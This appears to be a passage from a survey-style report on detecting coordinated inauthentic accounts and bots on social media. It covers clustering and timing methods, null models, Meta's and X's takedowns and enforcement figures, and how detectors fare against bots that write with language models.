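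In some clusters in the username study, a username would move from another account to a central one and later move back. The researchers took this as a sign that someone had hijacked the name and returned it for a ransom. In another cluster, six accounts shared seven usernames, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both supporters and opponents of Trump.

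To find coordinated accounts posting about the Hong Kong protests, a program reduced each image to a count of its red, green and blue values, so that slightly cropped or brightened copies still matched. One cluster of accounts posted images supporting the protests, and two posted images opposing them.

The cryptocurrency study looked for "pump and dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up an asset they own and then sell it. On each day of one week in December 2017, the prices of three coins jumped after large volumes of synchronised tweets about them. The researchers warn that such volatile prices make it hard to say whether the tweets caused the jumps.

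Pacheco and colleagues checked precision in three of the studies by hand-labelling accounts in the clusters. They did not measure recall, which would have required knowing about coordinated accounts the method missed.

### Requiring accounts to act at the same time

Ana and Ben would count as similar even if Ben retweeted everything a month after Ana. Many other methods count a shared action only if both accounts took it within a set period, called a time window. Fabio Giglietto and colleagues, for example, used a time window to study coordinated link sharing on Facebook around the Italian elections of 2018 and 2019. Research of this type uses windows of ten seconds to a minute, according to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026). A short window excludes most coincidences but misses loosely organised groups.

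Weber and Neumann (2021), in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media*, divide time into consecutive windows and add up the evidence across them, giving recent windows more weight. Two retweets a second apart can therefore fall on opposite sides of a boundary and not count as a match. Overlapping windows avoid this but require more computation.

The largest reported success of a time-window method was SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used on its own site and on Instagram. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. SynchroTrap recorded each action as an account, a time and an object. The object could be the page an account liked, the person it followed, or the IP address (the network address of an internet connection) it logged in from. Two actions matched if they involved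 the same object and happened within a set period, such as an hour, of each other.

SynchroTrap then calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of accounts, which is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If two accounts each follow ten people and eight of those follows match, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. The system linked pairs whose similarity was above a threshold and treated each connected group of accounts as a cluster. Facebook acted only on large clusters, because its security team had found that almost all accounts in clusters of more than 200 were malicious.

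In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Security staff inspected random samples and estimated its precision at 99.0 percent for page likes, 99.7 percent for Instagram follows, and 100 percent for app installations, photo uploads and logins. Facebook's other detectors had missed at least 70 percent of these accounts in every category where a comparison was possible. SynchroTrap's recall is unknown.

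Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Among those that staff reviewed for installing rogue apps, attackers had hijacked 43 percent with malware and 21 percent by tricking their owners, and only 29 percent were fake. A hijacked account has a real history and friends, so its profile contains little evidence that an attacker controls it.

Cao and colleagues suggest that an attacker's accounts act in step because the attacker controls them from a limited number of machines, often rented, and has customers who want a certain number of likes or followers by a certain date. An attacker could avoid detection by spreading the actions over more time or more IP addresses, but this costs more and earns less. Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many accounts can evade the system while acting on one object, but the limit is too high to be useful. With the paper's example values,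 one-hour windows over a week, it has 50 digits. The protection therefore comes from the attacker's expenses, and it weakens if accounts become cheaper to run.

### Coordination does not imply deception or harm

Facebook's figures are strong evidence that large groups acting in close synchrony from shared machines are usually malicious. Coordination is much weaker evidence of malice when groups merely share hashtags or links. On one day in the midterm election study, the largest cluster consisted of 404 accounts that had posted through "Backfire Trump", an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. A pair of accounts in the same study had promoted a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare group. The method correctly identified these accounts as coordinated, but that doesn't mean they were fake or deceived anyone.

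Innocent groups can leave the same traces as a covert campaign. Fans promote a singer's new album together, activists agree on a hashtag, and journalists in a newsroom share a colleague's story within minutes. People can also act alike without any contact. Pacheco and colleagues give the example of readers who post identical messages by using the share buttons on news websites.

Mannocci and colleagues treat authenticity and harm as separate properties of a coordinated group. Many participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities to escape government surveillance, which made their coordination inauthentic, but it was largely harmless. Some hate groups organise harassment under their members' real identities, which makes them authentic and harmful. Facebook's category of coordinated inauthentic behavior covers only some of these combinations. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok coordinated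 to reserve large numbers of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and later cancelled them, which left many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behavior, because the teenagers neither used fake accounts nor tried to mislead Facebook users.

Reading the posts does not always reveal why a group of accounts posted similar text. After the 2020 US election, dozens of Twitter accounts posted nearly the same story about divorcing a partner who had voted for Joe Biden and moving to another city. A researcher who examined the accounts concluded that they were not automated. Weber and Neumann, who describe the case, could not tell whether the posts were an attempt to damage trust in the election or a joke that had spread.

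Researchers outside the platforms have few ways to establish deception. According to Mannocci and colleagues, these researchers have nearly always treated automation as a sign of deception, usually by looking up the accounts' bot scores. This reintroduces the errors of bot detectors. It also misses trolls and anonymous dissidents, who can hide their identities without automation. Platforms can check login records and IP addresses, and have used them when removing campaigns.

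The harm coordinated accounts do depends partly on whether anyone pays attention to them. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) studied how 49,331 tweets spread during the 2019 UK election campaign. They describe the accounts they examined as coordinated, not inauthentic, because the data could not show whether the accounts were genuine. These accounts had little influence on how the tweets spread. Results for state-backed operations in other countries varied widely. In simulations, the accounts in several of these operations were at least as well placed to spread messages as the best-connected accounts in their networks.

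### How much similarity is surprising?

Whether a group counts as coordinated depends on how strong the researcher requires the links between accounts to be. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 1 or 0.5 percent of links in three of their studies. Such a rule always keeps some links, even on a network where nobody is coordinating. Another common rule, keeping links at least one standard deviation stronger than the average, has the same weakness. Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers usually choose thresholds without much theoretical justification, and that a value suited to one dataset may not suit another.

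A better threshold requires a null model, which is an estimate of how similar accounts would look if they were not coordinating. Busy accounts share many retweets by chance. Suppose accounts choose at random from 1,000 equally popular posts. Two accounts that each retweet 500 of them will have about 250 in common, which gives an unweighted similarity of 0.5. Two accounts that each retweet ten will usually have none in common, so a similarity of 0.5 between them would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

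Pacheco and colleagues left null models to future work, and two members of that team helped Silva and colleagues develop one in 2026. The model starts from a list in which each row contains an account and a post it retweeted. Shuffling the column of posts keeps every account as active and every post as popular as before, but removes any connection between particular accounts and particular posts. Silva and colleagues approximate this shuffle with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. A pair's p-value is the share of draws in which two accounts with the same activity levels are at least as similar as the real pair, so a low value means that chance rarely produces such similarity.

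In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, but the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active one. A fixed similarity threshold would have treated both pairs alike. Even so, a low p-value for one pair is weak evidence, because fewer than 1 percent of about 800,000 linked pairs had a p-value below 0.01, which is no more than chance alone would produce. Silva and colleagues therefore combine p-values across retweets, hashtags and links, and across all the accounts that each account resembles. Their null model does not account for shared interests, so supporters of an obscure football club could still look coordinated.

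Timing needs a null model too, and the choice can change the conclusion. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, took pairs of accounts that had acted on the same item and tested whether they had done so closer together than chance would explain. They compared four versions of chance on 26 operations that platforms had identified, looking separately at seven types of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag. For each combination they asked whether the signal was strong enough for a practical test to detect:

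| What the null model treats as chance | Share of cases with a detectable signal |
|---|---|
| Actions spread evenly over the whole period of the data | 84% |
| Actions spread evenly over each account's active period | 81% |
| Each account's usual daily rhythm | 54% |
| The times at which all accounts acted on the item | 36% |

Accounts whose owners sleep at the same hours can look coordinated under the first two. The last removes the rush to share breaking news, but it may also remove real coordination, particularly if most of the accounts that shared an item belonged to the campaign.

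Small groups are harder to detect than large ones. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the pair's p-value. The average score is zero among independent accounts and higher within a coordinated group. For a small group of k accounts among n, no test is reliable if the group's average score is below about √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)). On a network of 10,000 accounts, this limit is about 0.3 for a group of 100, but for tests fast enough to run in practice it is about 1.0. A different formula applies to larger groups, and the limit for a group of 1,000 is only about 0.014. These limits assume that the scores of different pairs are independent, which isn't quite true because the same account appears in many pairs.

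### Testing the methods on known operations

Researchers seldom know for certain which accounts were coordinated, because the people behind a covert campaign rarely admit to it. Mannocci and colleagues write that many studies could only check afterwards whether their clusters looked suspicious. Other studies use lists of accounts that platforms, mainly Twitter, attributed to information operations, but these lists don't show which of the accounts acted together.

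Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine such operations. AUROC averaged about 0.75 but ranged from nearly 1 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34, worse than guessing, for an Iranian one. These figures cover only accounts active enough to compare, about half of the roughly 9,800 labelled. An earlier benchmark by Iannucci's group, *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), is stricter because it counts coordinated accounts that it excluded for low activity as misses.

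On the 26 operations, the best of 20 earlier methods had a median F1 of 0.39. The new method of Iannucci and colleagues reached 0.62 using only reposts and 0.40 using all types of action. Both results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work on an unknown campaign. The earlier methods were scored on whichever cluster best matched the labels, and the new method was given the number of accounts to find. An investigator would not have the labels or that number.

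The null model that spreads actions over each account's active period gave the best results, although it also made many ordinary accounts look coordinated. Iannucci and colleagues suspect a flaw in the data. The dataset's creators chose ordinary accounts that had used an operation's hashtags on the same dates as the operation, and collected at most 100 of each account's posts from those dates. The ordinary and coordinated accounts may differ in timing partly because of how they were collected, much as the word "earthquake" separated bots from humans in an older dataset. Another possible reason is that platforms mostly catch careless operators, so the labels leave out campaigns that hide their timing better.

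Iannucci and colleagues also found that a tightly connected cluster alone is not evidence of coordination. Using the null model based on daily rhythms, they identified 51 cases in which the known operation's signal should have been too weak for any test to detect. In 47 of them, a search still found a cluster significantly denser than chance would explain. Only 15 of the 51 clusters contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection of the same size likely would.

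## What did platform takedowns and large-scale moderation achieve?

Platforms can see private records that outside researchers cannot, and they can remove the accounts they find. At Meta, small teams of investigators trace particular covert campaigns, while automatic systems remove ordinary fake accounts in much larger numbers. Meta (2026) told a UK Parliament committee in May that its latest threat report covered six covert networks, which together had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 Pages (public profiles for organisations or causes) and 704 Instagram accounts. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta also acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook.

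### A policy against deception, whatever the content

Gleicher (2018), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in a video how "coordinated inauthentic behavior" differs from "fake news". A network can break the policy against such behavior even if everything it posts is true. One Russian-run network that Meta removed in 2026 had promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential representative. Someone who posts falsehoods under their own name does not break the policy, although other rules may apply.

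Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, covers networks of accounts, Pages or groups under the same control that use deception to mislead Meta or its users, or to evade enforcement. The deception counts as coordinated inauthentic behavior if it is particularly sophisticated, false identities are central to it, and the operators try to avoid detection or appear authentic. Meta also acts against less serious deception, but Gleicher (2020) acknowledged in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that the line between acceptable and deceptive conduct is not always clear in these cases.

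Because the rule concerns conduct, investigators don't have to decide which side of a political argument is right, and they can apply the same standard to foreign and domestic campaigns. One clause in the policy depends on content. It bars a government that blocks social media for a sustained period from using its official accounts to deny violence in an unlawful attack on another state.

Meta has changed the definition several times. An earlier version covered only campaigns that mainly sought to manipulate public debate, and it explicitly banned misleading people about how popular a post was or who controlled an account. The current version drops that condition and lists fewer kinds of deception, although its ban on deception about identity probably still covers many of the cases it no longer lists. If a covert network has created or taken over a group that real people use, Meta may now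 remove the operators and leave the group in place.

### From a tip to publication

Meta's investigations can start with its own monitoring or with a tip from researchers, another company or the police. Its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) describes a case in which investigators looking into suspected covert activity in the Middle East found a network of invented people posting about US politics. The operation probably began on X in 2024 and later expanded to Instagram. A core of "creators", including a fictitious American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, wrote original posts and used AI-generated photographs. A larger ring of simpler "amplifier" accounts liked, shared and commented on their posts.

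The investigators then had to work out which accounts belonged together and who ran them. Operators of this kind may use new devices with no link to earlier accounts, and route their connections through other computers to hide their location. Meta's team connected the accounts using technical evidence and similarities in behaviour, and found signals linking them to individuals in Iran. The report does not describe those signals, perhaps because operators would then learn to hide them, so readers cannot check the attribution themselves.

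In one case, Meta removed 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts. It publishes technical indicators from such cases so that others can look for the same operators, and gives vetted researchers access to posts from the networks it removes. It also shares leads with other companies. After Meta told OpenAI about a Russian network that used AI models, OpenAI investigated and removed it from its services.

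A platform can remove accounts before it knows who is behind them, as Facebook did with 32 Pages and accounts in July 2018. Meta's *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018) explains that the company announced the case early because the accounts were connected to protests planned in Washington the following week.

### Evidence that only the platform has

Three cases in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, illustrate what private records add:

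- **Devices.** More than 500,000 accounts and Pages used AI-generated images and fake giveaways to find victims for gift-card fraud. They appeared to come from many countries, but a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of them. Meta traced the core of the network to individuals in Nigeria.
- **Payments.** A network run from France and Spain spent about $21,400 on advertising, mostly in US dollars, to reach people in France and several African countries. Meta found links to freelancers who were probably working for Russians.
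- **Registration.** Someone in Pakistan had mass-produced about 575,000 accounts, most of which lay dormant. Meta believes they were stock for later use in scams, since older accounts look more trustworthy. Details recorded at sign-up helped to give them away.

Most of the methods in the previous two sections would have missed the dormant accounts, because accounts that post nothing leave no behaviour to compare. Their one visible flaw was their Hindi names, which a program had apparently assembled without regard for the language. Meta compares one of them to calling a person "SSSSS KKKKK".

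Outsiders can sometimes find useful clues in public data. Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) describes a network that praised the US military in Arabic, Farsi and Russian. The network posted mainly during office hours on the US East Coast, when many of its intended readers would have been at home or asleep. Posting hours can suggest where the operators are, but cannot identify them.

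### The layers of everyday moderation

Most fake accounts never reach an investigator. Platforms try to stop them with a series of checks that take less work than an investigation, and leave only a small share of cases to people.

Platforms start checking for fake accounts at sign-up. Meta blocks millions of attempts to create them each day, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Accounts that get through then face rate limits, which cap how often an account can post, follow or message others. An operator can stay below the caps, but then needs more accounts or more time to do the same work. Automatic classifiers also examine new and existing accounts, and often detect a fake within minutes of its creation.

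User reports can reveal what the software missed, but people report only what they recognise as a problem. The giveaway posts in the gift-card fraud looked like ordinary junk to most readers, and donors to a fake charity may never learn they were cheated. Reports can also be malicious. Meta lists "mass reporting" as a form of abuse in which groups coordinate complaints to get someone's account or posts wrongly removed.

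Human reviewers handle some of the cases that software cannot settle. Meta's advertising policy on *Inauthentic Behavior* mentions a team of more than 15,000. In December 2025, the company announced that it would rely more on large language models and keep people for the most sensitive and difficult decisions. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), these models detected celebrity impersonations better in one test than its existing automatic systems and human reviewers did.

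Platforms can also require flagged accounts to pass a test designed to show that a real person is using them. X began doing this in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The test gives people the software wrongly flagged a quick way to keep their accounts.

Users who lose an account or a post can usually appeal. On Meta's platforms, a few disputes go on to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up and funds. The Board had been working for about five years before it agreed to examine how Meta disables accounts, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes as a first.

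Not every violation leads to removal. Advertisers could collect between 8 and 32 strikes for financial fraud before Meta banned them, according to a New York Times report cited by VAB, a trade group whose television members compete with Meta for advertising money. VAB concluded, in an analysis described by PPC Land, that Facebook should have banned far more than the 3.5 billion accounts it removed in 2025. The thresholds suggest that Meta had a high tolerance for fraud by advertisers, but they provide little evidence that 3.5 billion removals were too few, because most fake accounts never buy an advertisement.

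### What the published figures measure

The number of fake accounts that Facebook removes varies widely from quarter to quarter, while its estimate of how many remain hardly moves:

| Quarter | Fake accounts removed | Estimated share of active users who were fake |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2019 | 2.19 billion | 5% of monthly users |
| July to September 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
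| October to December 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

The 2019 figures come from *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months* (Youn, 2019), and the 2025 figures come from a report that Meta (2026) submitted under the EU's code on disinformation. Segarra (2019) pointed out in *Facebook Removed 2.2 Billion Fake Accounts This Year* that the total for early 2019 was almost as large as Facebook's active membership of 2.38 billion. Many of the removed accounts had existed for only a few minutes, so the total does not mean that half the people on Facebook were fake.

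Removals had nearly doubled from the previous quarter, when Facebook disabled 1.2 billion accounts. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, attributed the increase to automated attacks that tried to create large numbers of accounts at once. An attacker with a script can therefore add hundreds of millions of removals to the total, even if no user ever encounters the accounts. Meta does not count attempts that it blocks at sign-up, so stopping the same attackers earlier would have lowered the reported total while protecting users better.

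The total also mixes serious and trivial cases. Meta counts a personal profile as fake if it represents a business or a pet, although it prioritizes accounts intended to cause harm.

Meta also reports that its systems found 99.9 percent of the fake accounts it acted on in late 2025 before any user reported them. This figure leaves out the fake accounts Meta missed, so it is easy to confuse with recall, the share of all fake accounts that were caught, but does not measure it. If a platform had two million fake accounts and removed one million, of which users had reported 1,000 first, this rate would be 99.9 percent while recall would be 50 percent.

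Prevalence, the estimated share of active accounts that are fake, comes closer to what users experience. On a network with two billion daily users, 5 percent would be 100 million accounts. Social Media Today notes that many people doubt Meta's estimate because of the fake profiles they come across. Their experience is weak evidence, since fake accounts may be concentrated in certain groups or comment threads, but outsiders have no better way to check. The 2019 and 2025 estimates cover different populations, so we can't tell from them whether the problem has grown.

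Meta's figures on wrongful removals cover posts and other content, not accounts disabled by mistake. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that more than 90 percent of its removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91 and 92 percent at the end of June 2026. A software bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled false positives.

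Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. Both figures can be right, because people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter and nearly all of them are harmless. But 0.1 percent of 200 billion is 200 million, so Meta could still have wrongly removed a very large number of posts.

### The dispute over Twitter's 5 percent

Elon Musk's $44 billion deal to buy Twitter in 2022 gave an outsider a strong reason to challenge the platform's estimate of false and spam accounts. Twitter had told investors for years that such accounts made up fewer than 5 percent of its "monetizable daily active users", meaning accounts that logged in on a given day and could be shown ads. It had 229 million of these users in early 2022. Musk agreed to the purchase in April, said in May that it was on hold until he saw evidence for the 5 percent figure, and tried to withdraw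 in July. Twitter sued to make him complete it.

Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, said that reviewers examined thousands of randomly chosen accounts each quarter, using private information that included IP addresses, phone numbers and what each account did when it was active. According to Musk's court filings, the sample was about 100 accounts a day, which he considered far too small. But that is about 9,000 accounts a quarter, and if 5 percent of a random sample of that size are fake, the margin of error is only about half a percentage point. It was harder to know whether the reviewers judged the accounts correctly, and if they missed half of the fakes, a larger sample would not have corrected the estimate.

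An analysis for Musk's side used Botometer to estimate that about a third of visible accounts were false or spam. His lawyers inferred from this that at least 10 percent of daily users were. Twitter replied that Botometer had earlier rated Musk's own account as likely to be a bot. It later emerged in court that two data firms working for Musk had produced estimates of 11 percent and 5.3 percent.

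Outsiders could not settle the matter because they did not know which accounts Twitter counted as daily users, so they could not sample the right population. An account can post every day without being counted, and many people who are counted only read. Musk's team gained access to the full stream of public tweets, but the stream did not include the login details and phone numbers the reviewers relied on. The two sides were also measuring different things, because Twitter allowed many automated accounts.

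Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the trial, so no court decided whether the figure was right. An independent auditor with access to Twitter's user list and private records could have labelled a fresh random sample and compared the results.

### X's removals in 2026

Under Musk, X has announced several large removals this year. In July, it removed 42,000 accounts that used AI chatbots to reply to people automatically. Nikita Bier, the head of product, wrote that engaging with users this way "without a human in the loop" conflicted with X's mission (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). X posted updates on the campaign for 24 hours (Montti, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, 2026). One user thanked Bier but guessed that millions more such accounts remained.

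Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior applies only when accounts deceive people about their identity. Bier objected to automation itself, which would rule out even a chatbot that is labeled as one. A rule against automation makes sense on a site meant for human conversation, but not on an agent network.

In August, X announced that it had identified a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts, which it suspected of being Chinese. The announcement focused on about 200 accounts that had posted about the effect of AI data centers on electricity prices and the power grid. X acknowledged that the debate was legitimate. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about the operators, their links to China, how many people had seen the posts, or what the other accounts were doing. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the size of the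 political campaign from the total number of accounts.

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections on 3 November, X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia. News reports described the links as alleged (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*; Grenada Chronicle, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms*). X may well be right, since it has the login records, but outside researchers no longer have free access to its data, which makes the links much harder to check independently.

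### Did the removed networks come back?

Meta has removed many covert networks. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) reports over 50 removals in a year. By 2021, the company had found more than 150 campaigns in over 50 countries, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). The August 2026 report attributes 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China since public reporting began, but its main conclusion is that disruption usually displaces threats and rarely eliminates them.

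The Russian campaign Doppelganger is the clearest example. Meta first reported it in 2022 and has blocked it since. By late 2024 its operators were buying large numbers of crude advertisements that showed a short text over an image, with no link. This activity stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same tactics but a new target, Hungary, shortly before the election there. In late May it turned back to France and Germany.

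Meanwhile, organisations behind Doppelganger started smaller and more careful campaigns. One tried to help a party in Armenia's June election. Its Facebook Pages had about 9,600 followers and its Instagram accounts about 10,400. Another, aimed at Moldova, the United States and other countries, published opinion polls with leading questions under the name of an invented research institute, then advertised the results.

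Meta argues that constant pressure lowers the quality of these campaigns and reduces their reach. It reports that its systems usually block Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them. If so, Doppelganger reaches few people on Meta's platforms, and the new campaigns are still fairly small. That is an achievement, but the evidence comes from Meta, whose own work is being judged. An independent test would need data on how many people saw the posts before and after a removal, and on what happened to similar campaigns that Meta left alone or had not yet found.

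The size of a removed network is a poor guide to its audience, as these cases from Meta's two 2026 reports show:

| Network | Accounts and Pages removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant accounts from Pakistan | About 575,000 | Few connections, if any |
| Influence-for-hire firm in Israel | 1,263 | 32,500 for Pages, 248,000 on Instagram |
| Fictitious Americans run from Iran | 304 | 15 for Pages, 41,000 on Instagram |
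| Campaign run from France and Spain | 38 | 184,200 for Pages, 5,400 on Instagram |

The smallest network had the most followers on its Pages, while the largest had reached almost nobody. Follower counts can include fakes, and the Israeli network used automated accounts to make its main accounts look popular. Meta writes that it stopped the Iranian operation before it built an authentic audience, which implies that few of its 41,000 followers were genuine or interested, but Meta does not publish a breakdown.

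A rise in the number of repeat offenders removed does not by itself show that detection has improved. Meta reported that its teams removed significantly more returning members of criminal organisations in 2025 than in 2024 and credited better detection, but removals would also have risen if more of them had come back.

Removing accounts hurts an operator only as much as it costs to replace them. Suppliers like the one in Pakistan keep that cost low by creating accounts in bulk before anyone needs them. Meta has therefore joined with other organisations to target things that are harder to replace than accounts. In an operation against scam centers in May 2026, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups, Coinbase froze over $3 million in cryptocurrency, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits, and Thai police arrested 63 people. But Meta sees signs that some of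 the scam centers are moving to other countries.

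## How well did detection hold up once bots used language models?

An operator who replaces removed accounts has to make the new ones look like different people. A language model makes this easy because it can write fluent, varied posts and replies for every account. Detectors can no longer rely on clumsy or repeated wording, but they may still be able to identify bots by whom the accounts follow, what they promote and how they act together.

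### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. ChatGPT turned down some requests with a standard reply in which it called itself an AI language model, and the operator carelessly let the bots post these refusals as tweets. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. Most were probably not bots, since they judged that 76 accounts in a sample of 100 belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, and 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts had such links.

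Individually, these accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, they mixed original tweets with replies and retweets, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. They were easier to recognise as a group because they mostly promoted cryptocurrency and each followed about 13 of the others, with much less variation than is usual among real people.

Botometer, which scored accounts one at a time, missed nearly all of the 1,140 bots. Its developers had trained that version before ChatGPT existed. Yang and Menczer also tried two AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave probabilities near zero even for the leaked refusals. OpenAI's detector did better. When the researchers averaged its scores over each account's tweets, it separated the bots from 1,140 human accounts with an F1 of 0.84.

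That result did not hold up on a random sample of Twitter accounts, where the same method flagged 815 of 1,986, or 41 percent. The researchers examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. They believed that bots using language models were still rare, in which case the false positive rate was around 40 percent. Very short tweets caused many of the errors. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60, well over the cut-off of 52.7.

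The fox8 case is now dated. Yang and Menczer expected later operators to filter out the refusals or use models that did not refuse. The search has been hard to repeat since Twitter ended free data access in 2023. Chatbot accounts have since become common, as X's mass removal in July 2026 showed.

Researchers still use the fox8 data because they have few other real examples. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each account's behaviour changed over time. The bots' pattern of posting, replying and retweeting changed about as much as people's. The make-up of their posts, such as the use of links, hashtags and images, changed more.

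### Can simulated bots stand in for real ones?

Researchers who create their own bots know exactly which accounts are automated. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,907 real accounts from six Reddit news forums with 1,000 simulated ones run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The bots' task was to spread false claims about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, and to join ordinary news discussions. They replied to archived posts in a copy of the forums.

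Qiao and colleagues then retrained 11 existing detectors on this dataset, BotSim-24, and on five older ones from Twitter. The table gives the accuracy of four detectors on three of the datasets:

| Detector | Information used | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Profile and activity figures | 97.0% | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Wei and Nguyen's neural network | Text | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
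| RoBERTa with a neural network | Text and profile | 95.1% | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| BotRGCN, a graph neural network | Text, profile and connections | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

A program that labeled every account human would be 65.6 percent accurate on BotSim-24. The detector that used only text was less accurate than that, and the one that combined text with profiles was barely more accurate.

The way the dataset was built explains BotRGCN's high score. The people in the archive had written their posts before the bots existed, so bots replied to people but people never replied to bots. A graph neural network can learn this one-way pattern, which has nothing to do with how bots behave on a live site. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and when they reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, accuracy fell at first.

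The other detectors' losses are also hard to interpret. The researchers modelled the bots' activity on statistics from the real accounts, so the bots were built to look normal on the figures the random forest used. Part of the drop may also come from comparing Reddit with Twitter, because profiles on the two sites contain different information. BotSim shows that a language model can produce accounts that defeat these detectors, but it doesn't show how often real operators do so.

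A newer detector seemed to reverse the decline. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, reported an accuracy of 98.46 percent on the fox8 data and 97.50 percent on BotSim-24. TRACE-Bot combines profile information, the sequence of an account's posts, replies and retweets, and the scores of two AI-text detectors. To find out which of these mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them in turn:

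| Information used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Profile only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.24% | 79.50% |
| Sequence of actions only | 88.16% | 55.00% |

The profile alone did as well as the whole system on one dataset and better on the other. This is a reason to suspect that these datasets share the weakness Hays and colleagues found in older benchmarks. All the fox8 bots probably had one operator, and many mentioned cryptocurrency in their profiles, while the human accounts came from datasets collected years earlier. In BotSim-24, a language model wrote the bots' usernames and descriptions. A detector could therefore score highly by recognising one operator's habits or one model's style. Wang and colleagues trained and tested TRACE-Bot on accounts from the same dataset each time. A fairer test would train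 it on fox8 and test it on bots from another operator.

The paper also swaps the numbers of humans and bots in BotSim-24. If the labels were also swapped in the experiment, the accuracy would still be correct, but the published precision and recall would measure how well the detector identified humans rather than bots.

### Hiding invented campaigns among real channels

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested methods that look for coordination. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to a copy of the data. A language model wrote the campaign messages, which were about fictitious organisations or vague rumours, and the ordinary news posts around them.

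One detector looked for identical text, another for shared links and a third for simultaneous posting. Each had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on campaigns with the feature it looked for, but did little or no better than guessing on the rest. Campaigns that use a language model don't need to post identical text, so the detector that looks for it has lost most of its value against them.

Another detector compared posts by meaning, using a model that turns each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. When each channel posted the campaign's message four times a day, this detector's AUROC was 1.00, however the posts were worded.

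Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel posted a vague claim only once a day, AUROC was still 0.94 or 0.87, depending on the writing style. But on average, no more than one of the ten channels the detector ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The ten campaign channels were more alike than most real channels, but less alike than the most similar real ones.

For the hardest campaign, a cut-off low enough to catch eight of its ten channels also flagged 16.6 percent of the real channels, or about 32. Only about a fifth of the flagged channels were therefore part of the campaign. The detector wrongly flagged about 30 percent of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relayed the same sources were the most likely to look coordinated.

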